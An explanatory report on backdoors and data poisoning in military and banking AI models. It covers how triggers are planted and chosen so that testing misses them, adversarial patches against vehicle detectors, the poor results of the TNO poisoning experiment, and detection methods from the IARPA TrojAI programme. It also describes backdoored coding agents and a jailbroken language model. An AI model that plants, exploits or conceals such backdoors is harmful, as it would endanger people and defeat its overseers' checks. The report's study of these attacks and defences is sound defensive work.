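# Hidden backdoors in defence and financial AI: harm before people can intervene

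## What a backdoor is and why response time matters

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model and that stays inactive until a specific signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger could be a visual pattern on a vehicle, a phrase in a document, or a date. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner has no particular reason to distrust it.

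In both defence and finance, a model can do a lot of damage in the minutes before anyone reacts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen AI-enabled military systems already deployed, including targeting platforms and loitering munitions, which are drones that search for a target and crash into it. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, says the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has indicated that banks may extend generative AI and autonomous agents to "material financial decisions". The OCC lists data poisoning and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties.

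Most current models learn from examples. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit those examples. Data poisoning means altering the examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first backdoor of this kind to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned its normal task from the rest of the data, but it also learned to assign the chosen class to any picture containing the patch, which acted as the trigger. Attackers want such a model to score high on both of the measures researchers use: clean performance, which is how well the model does without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on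 which it does what the attacker intended.

### Patches, mistakes and break-ins

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that makes a vision model err. A patch on a truck can work for two different reasons. One is that models have weaknesses nobody put there. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks describes how a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign, and how small changes to an image can make a classifier label a turtle as a rifle. NIST calls this evasion. The attacker changes only the inputs the model receives in use, not the model itself, and has to calculate the pattern carefully because only certain patterns work.

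If the model contains a backdoor, the pattern can be almost anything, because somebody trained the model in advance to respond to it. This takes more access, and NIST notes that backdoor poisoning is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. A copy of the model trained without the attacker's material would have no reason to react to the backdoor's trigger, but it might well be fooled by the tape.

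Backdoors and evasion attacks behave very similarly, and researchers have even used evasion patterns as backdoor triggers, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence programme on finding trojans in finished models. Backdoors can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. If a network keeps mistaking one class of object for another, someone may have planted the mistake, or the network may simply be badly trained. The programme's detection tools kept raising false alarms over plain misclassification. An investigator with only one wrong output after an accident would have even less to go on.

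Conventional hacking means stealing a password, exploiting a software bug or taking over a server. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A backdoored model can run on a fully secure computer where all the code works as its programmers intended. A virus scanner would find nothing, because the malicious part consists of ordinary-looking weights. An attacker may still use conventional hacking to reach a model's weights. Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Reese and colleagues mention files in a public model repository that contained malicious code and relied on no hidden trigger.

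### Where a backdoor can enter

Attackers can try to plant a backdoor as early as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which language models learn mostly from web text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number hardly changed with the size of the model, so a developer cannot count on a larger dataset to dilute the documents' effect. An outsider can attempt this without any access to the developer, but can't ensure that the documents survive filtering or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne describe the method as "spray and pray".

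Most buyers never see that stage. They adapt a pretrained model from a supplier or a public repository, so the model itself is the second way a backdoor can get in. Scanning the model on arrival may not help. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports an attack in which the backdoor stays dormant until the buyer customises the model, so a scan before then comes back clean. On standard image tests, the trigger worked on the customised model close to 99 percent of the time, while accuracy on everyday inputs stayed level.

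Fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to its job, uses smaller and mostly private datasets. An attacker therefore usually needs an insider, but can then study the filters and design poisoned data to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text. They cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned samples even with an exact description of the attack. Attackers can also poison checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that pass between teams and companies. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) shows that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead to coding agents running an attacker's code.

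Once training ends, a model is a file of stored weights, and an attacker can edit the file or swap it for another. Banerjee and Aarne worry about swaps but rank direct edits as a lower priority, because tampering leaves clear traces. Their examples are crude edits that damage the model, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes small changes to a finished model that implant a backdoor without retraining, which makes the low ranking harder to defend. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, would still expose any edit made after the developer recorded the checksum. This is the practical use of provenance, the record of where a model and its data came from and what has changed since. A checksum cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the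 first checksum was recorded.

An insider can use any of these openings, and can also alter the training code or the network's design. In the best-known incident, an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters story for this, which was based on a report by a Chinese news outlet. Little else about the incident is public, and the story does not mention a trigger.

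### Why ordinary testing misses it

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance, which standard accuracy figures usually reveal. A backdoor does not change those figures, so testing will find it only if a test includes the trigger.

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in a fraction p of inputs, and the tester runs n inputs drawn independently from the same mix that the system will meet in use. The probability that all n tests miss it is

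(1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million and n at 100,000, the probability that testing misses the backdoor is about 0.905. A million tests would still miss it 37 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent takes about three million tests. A deployed system that handles ten million inputs a day would receive the same trigger about ten times in that day.

The formula also makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes that testers will recognise a backdoor from one triggered input. A model with 99 percent accuracy makes about a thousand mistakes in 100,000 tests, and testers have no reason to single out the one caused by the trigger.

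The larger problem is that the attacker picks p. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need several conditions at once, including one that would not occur in the developer's own evaluations. Two independent conditions that each hold in one input out of a thousand occur together in one out of a million. If a trigger never occurs by chance, p is zero and the probability of a miss is 1, however many of these tests are run. Testing still measures ordinary reliability, but a clean result is almost no evidence against a trigger that somebody chose to keep out of the test set.

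### How delay turns into harm

If a buyer can't rule out a backdoor beforehand, much depends on what happens after the trigger appears. A simple model is enough to compare cases:

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The sum in brackets is the response time. It runs from the first harmful action until the system is no longer acting.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve outgoing transfers, and a backdoor makes it approve $20,000 a minute in fraudulent transfers that carry a trigger. Staff notice after 45 minutes, when a routine report fails to balance. They take another 20 minutes to decide what to do, because switching the model off will hold up every customer's payments and the manager who can authorise that is in a meeting. Disabling the model takes 10 more. The response time is 75 minutes and the bank loses $1.5 million. An alert after five minutes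 would save $800,000, whereas disabling the model twice as fast would save $100,000.

A backdoor lengthens these delays in ways that an ordinary fault may not. Staff have reason to wait because the model has performed well in the past. If they do stop it and rerun the old tests, it will pass, giving them reason to switch it back on.

The formula doesn't work for a single irreversible act, which has no useful rate. If a weapon fires one missile at a friendly aircraft, the harm is complete before anyone notices, and a faster response can't prevent it. The formula also assumes a steady rate. If the losses at the invented bank started at $20,000 a minute and doubled every ten minutes, the same 75 minutes would cost about $52 million, and the five-minute alert would save about $49 million of it.

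Rate and time to notice aren't independent either, because a patient attacker can keep the rate low so that nobody looks. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario in which a backdoored coding agent introduces flaws at a rate within the normal range, and its developer finds out nine months later. They also imagine a drone that doesn't engage any vehicle with a certain marker. Because that backdoor causes inaction, nobody may notice it until someone asks why the vehicle got through.

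### People in the loop and limits without people

A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. Only the second arrangement depends directly on response time. In the first, approval comes before any harm and can in principle prevent it, even if the harm would come from a single missile.

Danks recommends keeping people in or on the loop because the tricks that fool a vision model rarely fool a human, who would not mistake the turtle for a rifle. But he acknowledges that surveillance systems process more data than people can review, that sensors may discard the original image before anyone can look at it, and that people may not have time to examine the evidence even when they have it. His argument works when the output is obviously absurd, but an attacker who trains a backdoor into a model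 can choose a plausible error, such as labelling one type of truck as another, which a person who sees only the label would have no reason to question.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission, so the label "human in the loop" can be accurate for one mission and wrong for the next. In one of their example scenarios, a weapon selects a target from faulty sensor data and the operator cannot override it in time. They raise a similar doubt about decision-support systems, which recommend actions, such as which target to strike, to a person who formally decides. Such a system can shape a lethal decision without executing it. If the person approves whatever appears on the screen, the approval does little more than delay the action by a few seconds.

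Automatic limits, such as trading pauses, caps on orders and zones in which a weapon will not fire, take effect without a human decision. Stock markets adopted such limits after flash crashes, in which trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed. Accidents such as the trading firm Knight Capital's in 2012 are a reason for individual companies to have them too. At the invented bank, a rule that freezes transfers to new recipients once those transfers total $200,000 would take effect after ten minutes, even if nobody had noticed a problem.

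The limit works whether the cause is a backdoor, a bug or a typing error, so nobody has to diagnose the problem first. But a limit tight enough to contain an attack will sometimes block legitimate business, and an air-defence battery with a strict limit on launches could reach it during a real mass attack. An attacker who knows the limit can also stay just below it.

### What the public record shows

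As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a fielded weapon or a bank's model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They say most disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or simple poisoning attempts. Trials of the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Weapons software and banks' internal models are mostly not in public repositories, so those trials are only indirect evidence about them.

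Banerjee and Aarne state the opposite, that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening in the wild. Their main evidence is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), the first-hand account, reports that the model, with no internet connection, dropped its safety restrictions when a request referred to Pliny's published collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Figueroa and Pliny infer that the collection had entered the training data. That is plausible, but they show no training records, and a model that had merely absorbed a famous set of jailbreaks from the web might behave the same way without anyone deliberately planting a trigger. At most, the case shows that poisoning removed a chatbot's safety restrictions.

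Contamination of training data by a source close to a state is better documented. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl, a large web archive used for AI training, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. The content seems intended to slant a model's answers in general, and the paper does not describe a trigger.

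Banerjee and Aarne leave profit-seeking criminals off their list of leading threats because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They consider a scheme in which criminals bias the models that funds use for trading signals and then trade ahead of the funds, but judge it too uncertain to be worth the trouble. Practitioners seem to have similar priorities. OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, reports in *FIFAI II* that 71 percent of participants at a May 2025 workshop named social engineering, or manipulating people, among the sector's most acute AI-related security challenges, while 10 percent named adversarial attacks on models. These figures reflect participants' concerns and don't measure how often either kind of attack occurs.

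The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that a case would come to light. A dormant backdoor causes no incident, and an active one can look like an ordinary error. Armed forces and banks, which are best placed to find one, also have strong reasons to keep quiet. There is therefore no evidence in the record that backdoors have already caused a disaster in either sector, but we can't conclude from it that few are in place.

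## A poisoned detector of military vehicles

No backdoor has been confirmed in a fielded weapon, so the closest public evidence comes from laboratory work. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, tried to plant a backdoor in a model that recognises military vehicles. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports how well the attack worked and how well a new tool could detect the poisoned images. The attack was less effective than earlier work had suggested, and it is unclear whether it produced a working backdoor.

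### What a detector puts out

A classifier gives a whole picture one label, while a detector locates and names each object in it. For each object, the detector reports a bounding box (a rectangle given by the coordinates of its corners), a class such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software that uses these reports usually ignores detections below a chosen score. An attacker can therefore hide a tank by pushing its score below that cut-off, without making the detector call it something else.

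An attacker can also cause more kinds of error in an object detector than in a classifier. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes four kinds of backdoor for detectors. The trigger can make the model report an object that does not exist, change the class of the object beside it, change the class of every object in the image, or make an object disappear. In each case, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images to match the desired error.

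### The attack TNO tried

The attacker is assumed to be able to secretly change training images and their labels, but not to control the training itself. Liezenga and colleagues find this plausible because military developers, like civilian ones, have begun to use open datasets and pretrained models, and nobody inspects very large datasets by hand. They ruled out attacks that alter the camera's digital feed, since military networks should be too well defended for that. A patch doesn't require access to the feed, because the enemy can attach it to a tank or a building, where the detector's own camera picks it up.

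Public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, so the researchers assembled one from online pictures and called it MilCivVeh. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled vehicles in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a patch into a chosen share of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". This is the version of Chan and colleagues' attack in which one trigger changes the class of every object in the image.

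They then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned data. Both belong to a widely used family of fast detectors. They repeated this with nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, and tested each model on clean images and again with the patch in every image. The researchers had a printed patch in mind, but they added it only by software and acknowledge that a physical patch might behave differently.

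### What the poisoning achieved

Attack success here is the share of patched test samples that the model wrongly reported as military trucks. For clean performance, Liezenga and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds and names correctly. F1 combines the two into one score. A detector with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall has an F1 of 72 percent, which is below the plain average of 75 percent because a large gap between the two measures lowers the score.

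The table gives the patch size that worked best for each model and each share of poisoned images.

| Model | Training images poisoned | Highest attack success | Patch width (pixels) | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 15 | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 50 | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 30 | 87.9% |
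| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 10 | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 35 | 69.1% |

Chan and colleagues had poisoned 30 percent of the images and reached 48.5 and 75.7 percent with YOLOv3 on two standard sets of everyday photographs. Poisoning the same share of the military vehicle images gave at most 28.9 percent. YOLOv10's 39.4 percent looks like an outlier, since the other eight patch sizes gave between 17 and 24 percent.

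The drop in F1, shown in the last column, is a bigger problem for the attacker. The only runs that came near a 50 percent success rate also lowered the model's F1 by more than 20 points. A buyer who tested such a model on correctly labelled images would probably reject it, even without suspecting sabotage.

Even the modest success rates may overstate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that the poisoned models also mistook vehicles in clean images for military trucks, often at least as frequently as in patched images. Suppose a model reports 25 percent of unpatched cars and tanks as trucks, and 29 percent of patched ones. Its attack success rate is 29 percent, but the patch accounts for only four points of that. The rest comes from training on hundreds of wrong labels, which taught the model to often report cars and tanks as trucks, with or without a patch.

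Two other results support the same conclusion. Patch size had no consistent effect, which would be odd if the models were responding to the patch. When the researchers cut the poisoned share to 20 percent to reduce the damage from wrong labels, the attack success rate fell to 10 percent or less. They conclude that the mislabelled data seems to have caused the errors. A control model trained on the same wrong labels without the patch would show whether they are right.

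Another flaw in the measure is that it counts an attack as successful even if the detector also draws a second box around the same object with the correct class. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) reran one of Chan and colleagues' attacks, in which the trigger changes the class of a single object, and counted both kinds of box. The attack succeeded on more than 99 percent of objects by the usual measure, but the detectors still reported the correct class for 45 to 76 percent of them, depending on the model. Whether such an attack misleads anyone depends on how the rest of the system handles the conflicting labels.

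### Looking for the patch in the training data

Liezenga and colleagues also wanted to screen datasets before training, rather than search a trained model for its trigger. Their tool, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but unfamiliar patterns badly, so a patch should produce a large reconstruction error.

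A 25-by-25-pixel patch covers only 0.6 percent of a 320-by-320-pixel image, so its error would barely show in an average over the whole image. AutoDetect therefore slides a small window across the image, averages the error within each slice and keeps the slice with the highest average. It then compares that slice with slices of images known to be clean, and flags the image if such a high error is rare among them. For MilCivVeh, this comparison needed only 99 clean images, few enough for a person to check by hand.

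AutoDetect reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the military images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The best competing method the researchers tested on the same images scored 0.902, and a method borrowed from industrial inspection scored 0.538, barely better than chance.

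AUROC measures how well the tool ranks images, not how many false alarms a user should expect. On one of the everyday datasets, AutoDetect classified 95 percent of images correctly in a test where half the images were poisoned. Real datasets will contain a far smaller share of poisoned images. If the tool misclassifies 5 percent of both clean and poisoned images, a dataset of 100,000 images with 1,000 poisoned ones would produce 950 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. Someone would have to look through 5,900 images to find the 950, which is tedious but much less work than checking all 100,000.

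With its standard window, AutoDetect did hardly better than chance on patches of 15 pixels or less. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model, but in their runs with 30 percent poisoning, success rates were highest for patches of 10 and 15 pixels. If those patches caused the detector's errors, AutoDetect misses the most effective ones, but if the wrong labels caused them, the experiment never produced the kind of attack that AutoDetect is meant to stop. The researchers have yet to remove the flagged images, retrain the detector and measure whether it becomes safer.

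### Patches that need no poisoning

An enemy may be able to fool an untampered model with an evasion attack instead of poisoning it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested this on a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds and correctly locates more real objects and reports fewer false ones. The detector scored 56 on clean images and 6 when the researchers digitally pasted an adversarial patch on each car's roof. A random pattern in the same place lowered the score to 20, so covering part of the roof accounts for much of the drop.

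Woo and Lee present results for printed patches, which they credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. Seen from about 40 metres up, a patch on a car's roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. From a drone at 60 metres, the figure ranged from 21 to 75 percent, depending on the car and the light. Strips laid around the car reduced confidence more than a roof patch did in digital tests, but less outdoors, probably because small errors in position matter more for a pattern that has to line up with the car. A purely digital test can therefore mislead a defender about which attack to expect.

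A patch works less well at a distance because it takes up fewer pixels in the image, so neighbouring colours blend and the fine detail that confuses the model is lost. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US Air Force's research office, presents patches made from larger blocks of colour that survive this blending better. Because the blending depends on how many pixels the patch fills rather than its distance in metres, a zoom lens that gives the operator a clearer view of a tank also captures the patch in more detail.

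Most physical tests use people at close range. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to nine metres. The patches weakened as the camera moved away, with average precision on the people carrying them rising from 60 to 85 percent. They also weakened in brighter light. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. *AngleRoCL* (2025) notes that most patches made for stop signs work only from a fixed or narrow range of angles.

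*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a stronger result. A car drove towards a pedestrian from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. The detector recognised the person with more than 90 percent confidence when they held a blank sheet of paper, but failed to recognise them when they held the patch. This was a simple demonstration at walking pace, and the researchers say they could not fully control the background and lighting.

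Poor image quality can help the attacker. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, added random noise to patched images and tested ten classifiers. The patch misled an older network, ResNet-18, on 46 percent of images without noise and on more than 77 percent with it. Newer models built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, resisted much better, and the patch alone misled them less than 1 percent of the time. But the patches were optimised against three older networks, so an attacker who targeted the transformers directly might do better.

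Woo and Lee assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy would rarely have for a military system. But a patch designed on one model can also work on another. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on two detectors and tested it on a third that they hadn't used in the design. The third detector's mean average precision was 57 with a plain grey patch and 32 with the optimised one. Their real-world evidence consists of example pictures, so it doesn't show how often the patch works outdoors. Still, if an army adapts a public model to make its detector, its enemies can develop and test patches on that closely related public model.

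### How defences against patches hold up

Many defences try to find the patch in each incoming image and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Without any defence, average precision for detecting people in patched images was about 31 percent. The three best defences raised it to about 76 percent. One of them took around 30 seconds per image, too slow to track a moving vehicle. When the researchers tested it on printed patches, it also tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them.

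The defence that located patches most accurately did not restore the detector's performance best. This matters for AutoDetect because Liezenga and colleagues have so far judged it only by how well it spots patched images. Most of the defences in the benchmark also hardly reduced the damage from patches that look like natural pictures, though these patches did less damage to begin with.

Performance drops much further when the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs a pattern to defeat it. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten defences this way, all of which filter images or suspicious signals inside the model. The patterns covered a person's whole outfit, and one was designed to resemble ordinary camouflage. Average precision was 6 percent or lower for all ten defences. NAPGuard, one of the three best performers in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, managed about 2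 percent against one pattern and less than 1 percent against the camouflage-like one. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a good score against fixed patches is clearly weak evidence that a defence will work against an attacker who adapts to it.

Li and colleagues' own method trains the detector on images that already contain adversarial patterns. It kept average precision at 60 and 56 percent against the two kinds of clothing, and lowered it by less than one point on clean images of people. These tests were digital, apart from a few videos of people in printed clothes. This training looks like the best defence available, but the detector still misses a large share of its targets and is far from safe. The training is also designed for patterns that exploit a model's natural weaknesses. Nobody in these studies tested whether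 it would remove a response that an attacker had deliberately trained into the model.

### Is poisoning too clumsy to matter?

The TNO results support a sceptic's case. The attacker has to corrupt about a third of the training data to get an unreliable effect, and any competent test would reveal the damage, including the trials that armed forces run before accepting a system. Finding the right patch size and share of poisoned images took trial and error, which someone outside the developer's organisation couldn't do. Liezenga and colleagues themselves call poisoning attacks on detectors "underdeveloped". Dunnett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with larger datasets and other models. When they poisoned more of the data, the older attacks either stayed unreliable or ruined performance on clean data. It is also hard to see why an enemy would poison a detector if a printed pattern can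 fool an untampered one.

One objection is that the experiment was small and used easy images. MilCivVeh contains mostly large vehicles photographed from the ground, whereas many military detectors use aerial images in which vehicles appear much smaller. A fall in the model's score from 94 to 80 percent looks alarming, but a fall of the same size would be easier to miss in a model that already performed poorly. The researchers also varied only the share of poisoned images within a single small dataset, so their results don't show whether a dataset a hundred times larger would need the same share of poisoned images or only the same number. For language models, the number needed hardly changed with scale.

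The more serious reply is that Liezenga and colleagues tested a 2022 method that changes only the training data, while Dunnett and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the training process, such as a contractor or the supplier of a pretrained model. Dunnett and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises the model for recognising any object carrying the trigger. On a standard dataset, the detectors missed objects with the trigger about 97 to 98 percent of the time. On clean images, two of the three detectors lost only about one point of mean average precision, but the third lost six, which a careful buyer might notice.

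Their backdoor also worked on photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger attached, though less reliably. The detector missed these signs between 60 and 85 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 98 percent in digital tests. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an everyday object as the trigger and trains the model to respond to it at many sizes and from many angles. A tool like AutoDetect, which looks for patterns that don't belong in ordinary photographs, would be unlikely to flag such an object. *CIS-BA* (2025), however, describes research on detector backdoors as still at an early stage and says that triggers added by image editing have limited use in the real world.

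A buyer may not be able to clean a compromised model by fine-tuning it. Chan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, even on a separate clean dataset. When Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 or 100 clean images, the disappearance attack still worked on more than 40 percent of objects in most cases. A military developer would normally use more data and teach the model new classes, which might weaken the backdoor further, but none of these experiments tested that on military vehicles.

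The sceptic is therefore probably right about an outsider who slips bad pictures into a public dataset, because that attack currently takes too much effort and is too easy to notice. The argument is much weaker when the attacker supplies the pretrained model, and the growing use of such models was why Liezenga and colleagues were worried. A supplier also has a reason to prefer a backdoor to an ordinary adversarial patch, since a harmless-looking object can trigger the backdoor.

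### From one wrong label to a strike

Suppose a drone films a road and a detector examines each frame. A second program links the detections from successive frames into a track, so that the system treats a moving tank as the same object throughout. The system attaches a position to the track, ranks it by class and puts it on a list. An operator reviews the list and can approve a strike.

If a trigger hides a tank from the detector, the tracker has no detections to link and the list stays empty. The operator gets no prompt for a decision and, as with any backdoor that causes inaction, nobody may notice until the tank opens fire. A tank mislabelled as a civilian car is only slightly easier to catch. It has a track, but a list sorted by military importance will show it at the bottom or leave it out.

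The TNO attack was meant to cause a more dangerous error, because its target class was "military truck". If the backdoor had worked as intended, a single patch in view could have made the detector label every civilian car on the road as a military truck. Several such labels together would look like a convoy, which would make each one more believable. An operator who sees the video would probably recognise the cars, but one who sees only symbols on a map would not.

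The tracker offers some protection, since a single wrong frame rarely changes the outcome. If a trigger hid a vehicle in 60 percent of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of it staying hidden for ten frames in a row would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. But consecutive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle in the same light, so a trigger that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections change in unusual ways from frame to frame, which would catch a vehicle that the detector misses in some frames but not one that it misses in every frame.

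Sending a second drone to confirm the first one's report may not help. If both run the same model, they share its backdoor, and the second drone will repeat the error as long as the trigger is in its camera's view. An independent check would require a different kind of sensor, a detector from a different source, or a person looking at the picture itself.

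## The US intelligence programme to find trojans in finished models

Someone who buys a pretrained model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. In February 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor by examining only the finished model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

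Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to repairing backdoored models. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. The best detectors did very well on models similar to those their developers had practised on. Many did much worse when the task, the model or the trigger changed, and no team found a reliable way to remove backdoors from language models.

### How the tests worked

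Four research teams built detectors, and NIST ran the tests with several other laboratories. In each round, the evaluators trained a set of models for one task, planted backdoors in about half of them and split the set into three groups. They published the training group, with labels showing which models had backdoors. They kept the test group on NIST's servers, where a team could submit its software roughly every 12 hours. They held back the third group to check whether teams had tuned their software to the test group through repeated submissions.

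The software ran without internet access or human help, because IARPA wanted an automated check. A public leaderboard showed the results, and outside teams could enter. After each round, according to IARPA, the evaluators analysed the conditions under which the detectors worked.

The evaluators produced 19,264 models, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion weights. The early rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes a yellow square that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that changed the colours of the whole image.

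The programme later covered object detectors, text models, malware detectors and agents that navigate simulated worlds. The trigger for one simulated vehicle was a formation of other moving objects. When they flanked or followed the vehicle, it headed for the obstacle it normally avoided.

Each detector had to give a probability p that a model contained a backdoor. The evaluators first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. But a detector that gives a 99 percent probability of a backdoor in a clean model gets a penalty of 4.6 for that model. In August 2020, one method ranked models better than chance but still averaged 6.19, about nine times the penalty for always answering 50 percent.

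Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties. The programme eventually switched to AUROC, which here measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the model. A team starts with models it knows to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, software computes summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The team then trains a much simpler model to use these figures to tell clean models from backdoored ones. To check a new model, the software computes the same figures, and the simple model uses them to estimate the probability that the new model has a backdoor.

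One such trace appears in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger can turn any image into a "truck", the truck row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its weights tend to add up to more. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, looked for this with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose the rows for five classes add up to 10, 11, 11, 12 and 20. Then

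Q = (20 − 12) / (20 − 10) = 0.8

and the last class looks suspicious. The researchers found this trace for triggers that work on every class. A trigger that affects only stop signs would give the target row less reason to stand out.

Comparing individual weights is harder, because the units inside a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so two equivalent models may hold the same weight in different positions. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. For models trained from random starting points, this raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a handwritten-digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a traffic-sign classifier. But sorting discards each weight's position. It lowered AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one network design, whose models typically started from the same pretrained weights and so still had matching positions.

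Weight analysis is fast. One team's software analysed a whole round of PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes. The main drawback of the method is that it needs a set of similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The evaluators could make such a set, but a buyer rarely has one. An army that acquires one targeting model, or a bank that acquires one fraud model, would have to train dozens of comparable models and plant backdoors in half of them. The evaluators made later rounds more realistic by publishing fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

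Backdoors also seem harder to detect in larger models. When the dataset and type of trigger were held fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues treat this result with caution because the larger models also differed in design and produced more summary figures, which take more examples to learn from.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a basic version works like this:

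1. Take clean images of one class, such as stop signs, and choose another class as the suspected target.
2. Add the same arbitrary patch to every image.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for the target class, and adjust the patch to raise that score while keeping it small.
4. Repeat until the patch flips most of the images or the search stops making progress.
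5. Do the same for other pairs of classes. If one pair needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have a backdoor.

In symbols, let x be an image, t the colours of the patch and m a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The software searches for the m and t that minimise

average loss on [(1 − m) × x + m × t] + λ × size of m

The loss is low when the model gives the target class, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches.

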